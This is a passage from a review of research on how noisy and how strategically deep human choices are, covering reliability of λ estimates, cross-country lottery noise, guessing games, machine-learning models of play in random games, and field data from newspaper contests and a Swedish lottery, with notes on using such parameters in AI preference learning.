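People's noisiness relative to each other carried over a little between tasks. After allowing for age, someone whose choices were one standard deviation noisier than average in the butterfly task was about 0.28 standard deviations noisier in the box task and 0.19 in the memory task. Between the box and memory tasks, which had the least in common, the figure was 0.04 and could easily be chance. Eckstein and colleagues also simulated people who each kept the same parameters in every task. Real people's noise was less consistent than the simulated people's in two of the three pairs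 of tasks.

Unreliable estimates will always correlate weakly, as Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022) stress in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*. If λ has a reliability of 0.5 in each of two tasks, the estimates can't be expected to correlate above 0.5, even if each person's λ is exactly the same in both. Pike and colleagues tested 548 people and found that the strongest correlation between two λ-like parameters was 0.23 in the raw estimates and 0.35 after they accounted for estimation error. Both tasks were bandits, so the correlation between λ in a bandit and λ in a choice of tea or coffee is probably weaker still.

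Witte and colleagues got a more encouraging result by combining tasks. After simplifying two of their models, they extracted a factor shared by the λ-like parameters of their three bandit tasks, and this factor had a correlation of 0.78 over six weeks. People therefore seem to differ in lasting ways in how consistently they follow what they have learned. Part of this difference may be general ability, since the factor also had a correlation of 0.37 with working memory. But the statistical model removed measurement error from the factor, so an actual user's score would be less stable.

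### What a correlation of 0.5 permits

Most of the figures for learning tasks are close to 0.5. If λ follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that two people picked at random have the same order on λ in both sessions two times out of three, compared with one in two by chance. At 0.8, they have the same order about four times out of five.

Suppose the users of a system have an average λ of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and one user's estimate is 3.2. If the correlation between tests is 0.5, the best forecast of that user's next estimate is 2.6, halfway back to the average, with a 95% range from about 1.2 to 4. When one option is better by 1, the user might pick it anywhere from 77% to 98% of the time. This range of λ is only 13% narrower than the range for a user who hasn't been tested.

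The group's average λ can be estimated much more reliably than any one user's. Errors that raise some users' estimates and lower others' mostly cancel, so a few hundred people are enough to estimate the average for that task quite precisely. The effects of practice don't cancel, because practice raises λ for most people, so an average taken from beginners will be too low for regular users.

Mkrtchian and colleagues used people's parameters from the first session to predict each of their choices in the second. For gambles, the model assigned an average probability of 68% to the option people chose, compared with 50% for guessing, and a person's own parameters predicted choices significantly better than the group's average parameters. In the bandit task, the average probability was 42%, compared with 25% for guessing, but the group's average parameters predicted choices about as well as the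 person's own.

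## Comparisons between countries and groups of people

Because a group's average is easier to estimate than one person's value, a designer might take an average from one group and apply it to another. Most estimates so far come from university students in a few rich countries, so applying them elsewhere works only if other groups have similar averages.

### Guessing games in different groups

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average level of reasoning, for several populations that played the two-thirds guessing game. People played in groups of at least 14, except where the table lists a smaller group.

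| Group | People | Average guess | τ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community college students, groups of three | 24 | 47.5 | 0.1 | 0.1–0.8 |
| Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 0.3–1.8 |
| German students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 0.7–1.5 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 | 0.6–1.7 |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 | 1.1–2.2 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 | 1.4–3.5 |
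| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.7 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 2.7–3.8 |
| Caltech students, groups of three | 24 | 21.5 | 1.8 | 1.1–3.1 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 2.8–4.7 |

With the suggested default of τ = 1.5, the model predicts an average guess of about 33.5 in a large group. This is within 5 points of the actual average for four otherwise dissimilar groups: the executives, the German students, the 80-year-olds and the high school students. It is 9 points too low for the Caltech board and 14 too high for the game theorists. An error of one in τ generally shifts the prediction by 7 to 10 points, which matters because the closest guess wins the game.

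The high values may partly reflect what people expected of their opponents, since each group played against its own members.

The most direct comparison is between Caltech and Pasadena City College, a nearby community college, because students at both played the same games. The gap in τ between them was 1.7 in groups of three and 0.8 in pairs. In other, unpublished data, Camerer and colleagues found a gap of about half a step. Caltech students had a τ of 3.0 in large groups, 1.8 in groups of three and 0.8 in pairs. So both a group's τ and the difference between two groups depend on the game.

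Camerer and colleagues fitted one τ to each of five collections of other kinds of games. The estimates ranged from 0.73 for decisions about entering a market to 1.73 for a set of simple matrix games. Different people played in each collection, so these differences could come from the players or the games.

We can learn very little about differences between countries from this evidence. The German students' τ of 1.1 is well within the American range, and the gap between two colleges in the same part of California is larger than the gap between the German students and the American high school students.

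### Choice noise in 30 countries

The evidence comparing countries is much better for precision. In *All over the map*, L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) gave 2,939 students in 30 countries the same 28 lotteries. Students chose between each lottery and a list of sure amounts, and the amount at which they switched showed how much the lottery was worth to them. The researchers then fitted a model of risk attitudes that predicts these values.

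Their noise parameter, σ, is the standard deviation of the gap between the predicted and stated values, divided by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. σ works roughly as the inverse of λ, so doubling σ halves precision. The table uses the country estimates for men from l'Haridon and Vieider's supplement. The last two columns apply these estimates to a lottery that pays €20 or nothing. The final column gives the chance that a student picks the lottery over a sure amount when the lottery is really worth €3 more to them.

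| Country | σ | Typical error | Picks the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 0.134 | €2.70 | 87% |
| United States, China | 0.156 | €3.10 | 83% |
| France, Vietnam | 0.190 | €3.80 | 79% |
| Ethiopia | 0.233 | €4.70 | 74% |
| India | 0.244 | €4.90 | 73% |
| Nicaragua | 0.323 | €6.50 | 68% |
| Nigeria | 0.347 | €6.90 | 67% |

Noise (σ) was higher in poorer countries. In their regression, a country with a tenth of another's income per person has a σ about 0.07 higher, a difference nearly half the size of the American σ. But income predicts noise only roughly. σ was no higher among Vietnamese students than among French ones, and it was much lower among students in Ethiopia, the poorest country in the sample, than among those in Nicaragua.

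Differences between countries accounted for only about 30% of the variation in noise between students. Knowing which of the 30 countries a student came from would therefore narrow the likely range of their noise by about 16%. Adding the student's sex, age, height, grades and subject explained little more.

### Whether the experiment created the differences

Differences in pay probably don't explain the gaps between countries. L'Haridon and Vieider paid amounts with the same purchasing power everywhere and checked their conversions against the wages of student assistants. The payments were probably still larger relative to a student's usual budget in poorer countries. If λ is fixed, these relatively larger payments should have made choices more precise, but students in poorer countries chose more noisily. Enke and colleagues also found that even a hundredfold increase in pay barely improved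 most answers in Nairobi.

Students in Ethiopia received the instructions in English, so bad translation can't explain the extra noise there, but reading in a second language might. Foreign students had a σ 0.018 higher than nationals of the country where they took part, which would fit a language problem, though the two groups may differ in other ways too.

It is harder to rule out that some students understood the task less well. Students with better grades were less noisy, and students of the arts, humanities and social sciences were noisier than economics students. L'Haridon and Vieider suspect that mathematical training or ability is responsible. The share of economics students also varied between countries, from none in Cambodia to 96% in Brazil. But these effects are too small to explain the largest gaps. Being a woman, being a foreigner and studying the arts instead of economics would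 together add less than 0.06 to σ, while the gap between the United States and Nigeria is 0.19.

Noise also includes errors in the model of risk attitudes, which could fit worse in some countries than in others. When the researchers allowed for a more flexible relationship between money and its value to the student, the effect of income on noise hardly changed. But in a pilot with 330 people in Vietnam, presenting the lotteries in a fixed order instead of a random one reduced noise without changing estimated risk attitudes. A designer who applied σ from this experiment to a task with a different layout could therefore be wrong even for the same students.

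The remaining problem is that everyone in the sample was a student. L'Haridon and Vieider point to a representative sample of rural Ethiopians, whose risk attitudes resembled those of the Ethiopian students, and to a pilot that found almost no differences in attitudes between locations within a country. Both findings are reassuring about risk attitudes, but groups with the same attitudes can differ greatly in noise. If university students are a more select group in poor countries, noise could differ more between whole populations than between the students in the table.

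Hanaki (2019), in *Cognitive ability and observed behavior in laboratory experiments*, warns that participants' cognitive ability differs greatly between laboratories. Someone who compares one laboratory in each country can easily mistake a difference between universities for a difference between nations. Hanaki suggests that laboratories record participants' ability, which would at least let researchers compare people of similar ability.

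Differences between countries can also depend on how researchers measure them. Haering's survey of research on risk-taking reports that Chinese people appear more willing to take risks than Germans and Americans in unpaid questionnaires, but that the pattern is less clear in experiments with real money.

### Strategic reasoning across countries

Very few studies directly test whether level-k or QRE parameters differ between countries, and none is close to the lottery experiment in scale.

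*Cross-cultural differences in playing centipede-like games with surprising opponents* (Ghosh, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2019) compared students in the Netherlands, India and Israel, 50 from each country. The students took turns with a computer to steer a marble, and at each turn they could end the game or let it continue. The researchers scaled the pay so that in each country the worst result would buy a coffee and the best a pizza. Based on national scores for avoiding uncertainty, they expected Israeli students to be the most cautious, but they found no overall effect of nationality on the first decision.

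The experiment did find differences in particular games. Dutch students continued more often when the computer had just given up a payoff of 4 than when it had given up 2, as expected if they treated its earlier move as a clue to its plans. Israeli students did not show this pattern. However, Ghosh and colleagues did not estimate levels or λ, and their samples were too small to rule out large differences. In the baseline game, the Israeli students' odds of continuing could have been less than half those of the Dutch students. Of the 50 Indian students, 44 were men, compared with about half of the students in the other two countries.

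Experimenters in China tested QRE more directly, using matching pennies games very similar to those in earlier American experiments. When one of a player's options could win a large prize, American players favoured that option, while Chinese players stayed close to the Nash equilibrium. This looks like higher precision, but the experimenters could also explain it with a version of QRE in which players enjoy reducing the other player's earnings.

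Players who doubt their partner can appear to reason poorly. Hanaki describes a game played in Paris in which a player could take a sure €8.50 or choose an option that paid €10 if the partner picked the more profitable of two actions, and €6.50 otherwise. About a quarter of players took the sure amount in the later rounds. Some continued to do so even when they knew that their partner was a computer that would always make the choice that gave them €10. Doubt about the partner could not explain their decision, so they had probably misunderstood the game or were not paying attention. Cross-country experiments need a similar comparison between human and computer partners to separate trust from understanding.

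### Age and schooling

Children provide a good test of whether people acquire strategic reasoning gradually. In *Steps of Reasoning in Children and Adolescents*, Brocas and Carrillo (2021) studied people from age 8 to adulthood in a three-player game, which Marginal Revolution describes in *Are You More Strategic than a Fifth Grader?* (2021). The third player only has to match a shape shown on the screen. The second player earns the most by matching the colour of the third player's choice, so must predict that choice. The first player has to think one step further.

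The share of equilibrium choices rose until about fifth grade (age 10 or 11) and then levelled off. Most participants chose correctly either in every role or only in the easiest one, where they did not need to think about anyone else, so an average level would describe hardly any of them. Assigning a level by age would also be a mistake, because some of the youngest children always played the equilibrium.

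In other games, development takes longer. *Reading Minds to Win* (Alfonso, Brañas Garza and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,662 people aged 8 to 18 in a game where both players had private information, and found that their ability to choose profitable strategies rose steadily with age. *Exploring the capability to reason backwards* (Brosig-Koch, Heinrich and Helbach, 2015) also found improvement with age in a game that requires working backwards from the end, but the pattern differed between boys and girls. The age at which people reach an adult level seems to depend on the skills the game requires.

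For adults, the best evidence concerns the consistency of choices. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 decisions, people divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. Points usually cost more in one account than in the other, and the prices changed with each decision.

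A person contradicts themselves if they choose division A when they could have afforded B, and later choose B when A would have cost less. The consistency score measures how far a researcher would have to shrink the person's budgets to remove all these contradictions. A score of 1 means there are none. The Dutch adults averaged 0.881, which means their budgets would have to shrink by about 12% on average.

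Older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones. The gap was 3.3 points between people with low and high incomes, 2.6 between those with less and more education, and 2.4 between women and men. All these gaps are smaller than the one between the Dutch sample and 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment. The Berkeley group made more decisions (50), which gave them more chances to contradict themselves, so the gap would probably have been even larger if both groups had made the same number. But the Berkeley group was in a laboratory while the Dutch participants were online, and distractions at home may explain some of the gap.

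Consistency is related to λ but differs from it. Somebody whose attitude to risk changed halfway through the experiment would score badly even if every choice was precise, while somebody who always put every point into the same account would get a perfect score, even though this often means buying the more expensive points for no reason. Still, Choi and colleagues found that among households with similar incomes and education, a consistency score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more wealth.

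### Populations that nobody has measured

A designer using the cognitive hierarchy model for a new population first has to choose τ. *General Social Agents* (2025) identifies this requirement as the model's key limitation for predicting behaviour in new games. For adults without special training, a τ between 1 and 2 is a reasonable starting point for a standard guessing game. Camerer and colleagues' estimates suggest raising τ to 3 or more for people with strong analytical training who are playing each other. They also suggest that forecasts should allow for values close to zero, especially in unfamiliar games.

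When estimating precision, it would be safer to carry over the direction of an effect from one country to another than its size. In all 30 countries, l'Haridon and Vieider found that people became less willing to take risks for a gain as the chance of winning rose. But σ was 2.6 times as high in Nigeria as in the Czech Republic, so a default λ from one could be badly wrong in the other. If students in both countries valued one option €3 more than another, a system that assumed equal precision would conclude that the Nigerian students' preference was less than half as strong.

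Measuring the new population does not require an especially large sample. In samples of 50 or more people, Camerer and colleagues' intervals for τ were typically about one step wide. L'Haridon and Vieider tested about a hundred students per country, which was enough to estimate a country's difference in σ from the United States to within about 0.02.

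## Large datasets of games and prediction from one setting to another

Testing a hundred people gives a usable estimate for the task they did, but a designer often has to predict behaviour in a task nobody has been tested on. One approach is to pool many experiments and use the average. With enough games, researchers can also look for a pattern in how λ and levels vary between games, and use it to estimate values for a new one.

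### Pooling ten experiments

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, collected ten published datasets with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. In most of the games, each player had three options. They converted all payoffs to cents so that λ would be comparable across datasets. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the games, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. A model's rank on the games used for fitting matched its rank on the held-out games only 45% of the time, so a model's fit was a poor guide to how well it would predict new games.

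QRE predicted better than the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models in some datasets and worse in others. Quantal level-k, the most accurate of the established models, combines QRE's logit errors with level-k's levels of reasoning. Players at levels 1 and 2 make these errors, and a level-2 player can be wrong about how precise level-1 players are.

The fitted levels were lower than the τ of 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues recommended. In the pooled data, τ was almost certainly between 0.70 and 0.76. It was below 1 in eight of the ten datasets and close to 1.5 in only one, where it was 1.43. A shortage of options could hide higher levels, but it doesn't explain these low estimates, because τ was just 0.22 in the four games with more than five options per player.

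Some of the gap comes from the model. In the cognitive hierarchy, only level-0 players choose at random, so every careless choice counts as evidence for a larger share of level-0 players. A τ of 0.73 puts 48% of people at level 0. When Wright and Leyton-Brown added logit errors to the model, the estimate from the same choices rose to 1.12, which puts 33% at level 0. The estimated λ was 0.20 with payoffs measured in cents, so a person above level 0 would choose the better of two options 88% of the time if it was worth ten cents more.

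In quantal level-k, an estimated 32% of players were level 0, 42% were level 1 and 26% were level 2. Researchers who use these models typically assume that there are hardly any level-0 players, although earlier estimates ranged from none to about 40%. In another version of level-k, where errors are equally likely to land on any wrong option, the level-0 share could be anywhere from 1% to 42%, because a level-0 player looks the same as a more sophisticated player who made a mistake.

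Both the levels and the λs differed between the ten datasets. Wright and Leyton-Brown omit the λs for each dataset for lack of space, so the size of the differences in λ is unclear. They estimated the λs for the pooled data very precisely, but a designer can infer little from a precise average over ten datasets about how close the λs in a new dataset will be to that average.

For predicting new games, they recommend the cognitive hierarchy model with logit errors, which has only two parameters. By a rough calculation from their results, it gave each held-out choice a probability about 20% higher than random guessing would, or 40% instead of 33% in a game with three options. The most accurate model they tried had seven parameters and was barely better. The held-out games came from the same ten experiments, often with the same players, so predictions for a new experiment would probably be worse.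 They advise refitting the model for each application where possible.

### Two thousand games generated at random

Published experiments are not a fair sample of games, because researchers choose games to make a point. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes how Fudenberg and Liang exposed this problem with a simple level-1 model that predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. They trained an algorithm to recognise games where the model might fail, generated new games of that kind and had people play them. The model predicted play in those games poorly, even though people's choices followed a consistent pattern.

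Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated 1,208 games at random, rather than picking them by hand, for *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. Each game gave both players two options, with payoffs from 1 to 50 cents. Counting each game once from each player's side gives 2,416. They recruited 4,900 Americans online, and the 4,673 who finished each played 20 games, for a total of 93,460 choices. Participants faced a different opponent in every game and learned no results until the end.

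To judge how well a model predicts the share of people who choose each option, Zhu and colleagues compare it with two benchmarks. The lower one is random guessing. The upper one is a neural network, a flexible program that learns to predict the shares directly from the payoffs without any theory of how people think. A model's completeness is the fraction of the distance between them that it covers:

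completeness = (error of guessing − error of model) / (error of guessing − error of network)

The average squared error was 0.0875 for guessing and 0.0073 for the network, a reduction of 0.0802. A level-1 model with logit errors and some dislike of risk had an error of 0.0218, a reduction of 0.0657, so its completeness is 0.0657 / 0.0802, or 82%. The published scores average this measure with a similar one based on R², the share of variation that a model accounts for.

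The network would be hard to improve on much with another model that uses only the payoffs. Its predictions were typically off by 8.5 percentage points, but even perfect predictions of the true shares would be off by about 6.5 points, because only about 39 people played each game and the observed shares vary by chance.

### How a neural network supplies λ

In one example from the experiment, option A pays a player 17 cents if the opponent picks C and 30 if the opponent picks D. Option B pays 34 if the opponent picks C and 15 if the opponent picks D. If the player picks A, the opponent earns 20 from C and 7 from D. If the player picks B, the opponent earns 2 either way.

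A level-2 player imagines a level-1 opponent, who thinks A and B are equally likely. To this opponent C is worth 11 on average and D is worth 4.5. The logit rule turns that gap into a probability of C, using the λ that the player believes the opponent has. The player then weights their own payoffs by this probability. If the opponent is sure to pick C, B is worth 17 cents more than A, but if the opponent chooses at random, B is worth only one cent more. Finally, the logit rule with the player's own λ gives the chance of picking B. (The fitted models also adjust payoffs for risk.)

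The simplest models use the same λs for every game. In the more flexible models, Zhu and colleagues feed a game's eight payoffs into neural networks that output a λ for that game, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Training adjusts the networks until the predicted shares of choices come close to the actual ones, without giving them correct λs to learn from. The networks can then output a λ for games that were not in the training data. Another network can output the shares of people at levels 0 to 3 in the same way.

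The table shows the published completeness scores alongside typical errors in percentage points, calculated from the supplement to Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), an earlier version of the paper. The last column comes from a later experiment with 500 new games.

| Model | What varies between games | Completeness | Typical error, main games | Typical error, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | nothing | 22% | 40.3 | 41.0 |
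| Level 1 | nothing | 82% | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| Level 2, with a separate λ for the opponent | nothing | 86% | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Level 2, with a separate λ for the opponent | both λs | 96% | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Mix of levels 0 to 3 | both λs and the levels | 97% | 9.8 | 9.0 |

The completeness score for Nash equilibrium (24% in the earlier version) overstates how well it predicts choices, because the score uses only R². Nash equilibrium's typical error is larger than the 30 points you would typically be off by if you guessed that half of the people will pick each option. It usually predicts that everybody will make the same choice, which is badly wrong when people are divided.

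The fairest test of whether λ changes between games is to compare the two level-2 models. Letting only the player's own λ vary raised completeness from 86% to 94%, and letting the belief about the opponent's λ vary as well added two points. Variable levels added one more. Letting only the belief vary lowered completeness to 74%, even though this model includes the fixed one as a special case. Training can evidently go wrong, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence.

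These results suggest that people's precision changes more from game to game than their level of reasoning does. However, changes of level are hard to detect in a game with two options, because players at different levels may prefer the same option, as level-1 and level-2 players both prefer B in the example above. Cooper and colleagues' estimates also showed that a model with fixed levels treats changes of level as noise, so some of the variation in λ may reflect changes of level.

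People also seemed to expect much less precision from others than they had themselves. The average precision (λ) was 9.3 for players' own choices and 1.1 for the choices they imagined their opponents making. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a similar gap in their ten datasets, where level-2 players had a λ of 0.56 and acted as if level-1 players had a λ of 0.05, compared with an estimated 0.16 for real level-1 players. They point out that level-2 players who expect to meet some level-0 opponents would produce the same result without misjudging anyone's precision.

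### What makes a game complex

A network can output the right λ without explaining why one game produces more errors than another, so Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that predict the network's λ. They used a statistical method that drops features with little predictive value, then combined the remaining features into an index of complexity.

People were more precise when a game had an equilibrium that gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were less precise when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, and when their two options were hard to compare. The researchers measure the difficulty of comparison as the average size of the payoff gap between the options across the opponent's choices, minus the gap between the options' average payoffs. In the example above, B pays 17 cents more if the opponent picks C and 15 cents less if the opponent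 picks D, so the average gap is 16 cents. The options' average payoffs differ by 1 cent, so the score is 15. If B paid two cents more whatever the opponent did, the score would be zero.

The index also rises when a player's payoffs vary more, when the player's highest payoff is larger, and when that payoff exceeds the opponent's highest by more. These features have some of the largest weights, and they may have little to do with difficulty. Doubling a player's payoffs would raise the index, although the player would have to reason in the same way. McKelvey and colleagues found that λ fell when they quadrupled the payoffs in a single game. Part of the index may therefore measure the size of the payoffs, which affects λ whenever errors grow with it.

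Zhu and colleagues checked the index in a preregistered experiment with 1,008 new participants and 500 new games. After each choice, participants reported how certain they were that they had chosen the best option. They took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less certain about them (0.24). Their choices in these games also responded less strongly to differences in payoff, as in the main experiment.

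So the index captures some of the difficulty, but both correlations are weak. According to the supplement, it accounts for about a third of the variation in players' own λs and only 2% of the variation in their beliefs about the opponent's λ. The index therefore misses most of what the networks learned about λ. A designer who wants the full improvement in accuracy has to use the networks, and has no simple rule for adjusting λ by hand.

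### Predicting new lotteries and new people

The 500 new games came from the same generator as the first set, and the players came from the same website. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) studied prediction between settings that differed more, though with lotteries instead of games. They collected data on 44 groups of people from 14 papers, including l'Haridon and Vieider's 30 countries. In every dataset, people stated the sure amount that was worth as much to them as a lottery with two possible prizes.

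One study compared economic models with flexible algorithms that assume nothing about how people value risk. Prospect theory, one of the economic models, has four parameters that describe how people value gains and losses and distort probabilities. A random forest, one of the algorithms, divides lotteries into many small categories and predicts the average answer in each, then averages over many such divisions.

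When the researchers fitted and tested the methods on the same group, both algorithms beat the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error on average 6% larger than the random forest's. The order changed when they fitted a method to one group and tested it on another. They divided each error by the smallest error any method could achieve when fitted directly to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Prospect theory was therefore much less likely to fail badly, although its error could still be more than twice the smallest achievable.

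Prospect theory's advantage came from predicting how people value new lotteries, and it had little or no advantage in predicting new people. Andrews and colleagues tested this on the 30 countries, where people had valued almost exactly the same lotteries, and found that the forecast ranges were nearly identical for all methods. If flexible algorithms did worse because they learn quirks of one group that other groups don't share, they should have done worse in this comparison too.

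A simplified example from their paper shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A one-parameter economic model can match this with the right degree of risk aversion, and an algorithm can match it by always predicting $3. Both will be equally wrong about a second group that values the same lottery at $4. But if a new lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, the economic model predicts a value just under $11, while the algorithm still predicts $3. In the real data, the random forest did worst when every lottery in the first group had the same two prizes. Its predicted error was then about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times otherwise.

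These findings concern attitudes to risk. The models compared here predict one value for each lottery and have no precision parameter λ, so their success doesn't show that precision carries over from one setting to another. In l'Haridon and Vieider's data, noise differed greatly between countries even though the lotteries were the same.

Other evidence suggests that theory helps with prediction in new settings. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) combines a theory of individual choice with a learning algorithm. The combination predicted choices in unseen experimental contexts better than direct generalization from earlier data did. The studies of lotteries and games both support keeping a model of how people choose and fitting its parameters to data. Liang cautions that more empirical work is needed to establish how widely the advantage of economic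 models holds.

### Unstable parameters or a stable rule

In the random games, a model with the same λs for every game predicted noticeably worse, so a designer can't copy λ from a paper as if it were a constant. But λ changes predictably enough for forecasting within this family of games, since networks trained on one set of people and games predicted what other people did in new games.

It is less clear that the rule describes precision. If λ can take any value in each game, the logit rule can match any split between two options, as long as most people chose the option the model ranks higher. The networks have less freedom because they must predict λ from the payoffs, so their success on new games shows that errors follow a pattern. But the pattern could have causes other than precision. Zhu and colleagues fitted the choices of the whole group in each game and did not study differences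 between people, so some of the variation in λ could come from the bias that Golman found when a single λ is fitted to a mixed group. Concern for the opponent's payoff could also look like imprecision.

The cause doesn't matter much for forecasting how a crowd will split, but it matters more for an assistant with a single user, because the rule was estimated from group averages. Those averages could show that a choice is difficult for most people without showing how precise this user is.

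The rule also has a narrow range. It describes first attempts by online participants who could win at most 50 cents, so it can't show how λ changes with practice or larger stakes. The researchers left out every game whose only Nash equilibrium requires players to randomise, including matching pennies, which supplied much of the earlier evidence on λ. Newer data on games with simpler payoffs fill part of this gap. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Moore and colleagues had people play all 144 types of two-by-two game, and it compares the choices of language models with both sets of human data.

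A harder test would be to train the networks on games with two options and predict play in games with three, or in a guessing game with hundreds. Georganas and colleagues found that a person's level in one family of games did not predict their level in another, so the networks may well fail. For now, anyone modeling games with more than two options has to use a default value of τ. *General Social Agents* describes this problem for 1,500 newly created games. Fitting τ and training a network to estimate it both require human data from those games, so the only candidate was the published value of 1.5, about twice what Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated for the same model.

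Outside the laboratory there may be no table of payoffs to feed into the network. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that in real life the outcomes and the other person's intentions are often ambiguous. A further difficulty for a reward-learning system is that it is trying to infer the payoffs, so it could not look up λ before working out what the user wants. For each guess about the user's preferences, it would have to calculate the λ those preferences imply and then check how well the two together explain the user's choices. Some proposed AI objectives already let λ depend on the situation, but they still need a rule for how it varies.

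## Estimates from markets, lotteries and other field data

To estimate λ or a level of reasoning from people's choices, researchers have to know or assume what each option was worth to them. Outside the laboratory, these payoffs usually can't be observed, so researchers have looked for unusual settings where they are easier to work out, such as contests with printed rules, a market with public cost data, and a board game in which a computer can value every move.

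### Guessing contests in newspapers

The smallest step out of the laboratory is to run the same game with different players. In 1997, the Financial Times in Britain, the business daily Expansión in Spain and the science magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft in Germany invited readers to play the two-thirds guessing game. Readers had one or two weeks to answer. The Financial Times offered two return flights from London to New York or Chicago, Expansión about $800 and Spektrum about $600, compared with $13 in the original classroom sessions.

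Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compared the roughly 7,900 entries with guesses from students and economists. Their model combines several bell curves with a flat distribution for level-0 players. They fixed one curve near zero, for people who reasoned all or almost all the way to the equilibrium, and estimated the centres of the others from the data rather than assuming they would match the level-k numbers. Among newspaper readers, those three centres were 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 that level-k predicts. Readers apparently reasoned in much the same steps as students, but the share of people at each step was very different.

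| Group | People | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Students in class, five minutes | 138 | 31% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 14% |
| Students at home, one week | 119 | 23% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| Economists and game theory students | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

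The average guess across the three contests was about 23. This matches the average among the Caltech students for whom Camerer and colleagues estimated a τ of 3.0, twice their recommended default. A forecast based on the default would have been about ten points too high.

Extra time may explain part of the gap, but the evidence is mixed. Students who took the question home for a week were more often at level 3 than those who answered in class, but fewer of them came close to the equilibrium. Selection may also contribute, because newspaper readers can skip the puzzle if they find it dull, while students in a laboratory session have to submit a guess.

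Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 Spektrum readers whose comments on their guesses described the reasoning that leads to zero. Of these, 29 deliberately chose a higher number, so their guesses understated how far they could reason.

Other readers had information that they would not have had in a laboratory. At least 21 Spektrum readers ran their own contest among friends, relatives or pupils before entering. Half of them guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. The winning number was in that range in all three contests. One reader got 150 people to play on the internet, found that 14.8 would have won, entered 14.2 and lost to 14.7. A researcher who saw only that guess would probably classify the reader as level 3, even though the reader had relied on an experiment rather than working out the answer by reasoning.

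### A lottery for the lowest unique number

In early 2007, the Swedish gambling company Svenska Spel ran a daily lottery in which players picked a whole number. Whoever picked the lowest number that nobody else chose won at least 100,000 kronor. A good choice was therefore low, but not so low that somebody else would choose it too. People placed about 54,000 bets a day, or 2.6 million over the first seven weeks.

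In the online appendix to *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011), Östling, Wang and colleagues fitted a cognitive hierarchy model with noisy choices to each week's average daily pattern of bets. They also fitted a model in which everybody plays the Nash equilibrium but may be wrong about the number of bets. The fourth column of the table shows the number of bets that players would have to expect for this model to fit best.

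| Week | τ | λ | Bets per day that players expect | Actual bets per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.0034 | 22,319 | 57,017 |
| 3 | 4.17 | 0.0058 | 31,947 | 52,552 |
| 5 | 5.02 | 0.0069 | 33,862 | 57,997 |
| 7 | 6.12 | 0.0064 | 41,549 | 47,907 |

The first week's τ is close to the laboratory default of 1.5, but by the seventh week it had more than tripled, to 6.12. Taken literally, that value means that only about 6% of players reasoned two steps or fewer, which is hard to believe of lottery players. But television programmes reported the winning numbers, and the company's website showed a histogram of the previous day's bets, so players could spot a range that few people had chosen without reasoning about how others would play.

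Some of the change may have come from the computer that picked numbers for players who asked it to. In the first week, it chose at random between 1 and 15,000. After that, its upper limit was based on where 90% of the previous week's bets had fallen. Random choices count as level 0 in the model, so τ may depend partly on how many people used this option and on how the company set its range.

The same bets could also have come from players who reasoned perfectly but misjudged how many bets would be placed. In this version of the equilibrium model, players expected fewer than half the actual number in the first week, and their expectations then became more accurate. The cognitive hierarchy model fitted better every week, though it has two adjustable parameters and the equilibrium model has one. The researchers could not reject either model in the last two weeks. Apparently shallow reasoning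 in field data may therefore be the result of players having bad information about how many others are playing.

Östling and colleagues also ran a small version of the lottery with students in Los Angeles. An average of 27 people played in each of 49 rounds, choosing numbers from 1 to 99 for a prize of $7. Wang and Östling report in *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games* that players in both settings began by choosing very low and very high numbers too often, then moved towards the equilibrium. A model with τ fixed at 1.5 outperformed the equilibrium in six of the seven blocks of laboratory rounds. The laboratory version reproduced the lottery's early mistakes well, but it is less useful for estimating τ among experienced players, because the lottery's own estimate was close to 1.5 only at the start.

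### Telephone companies choosing cities

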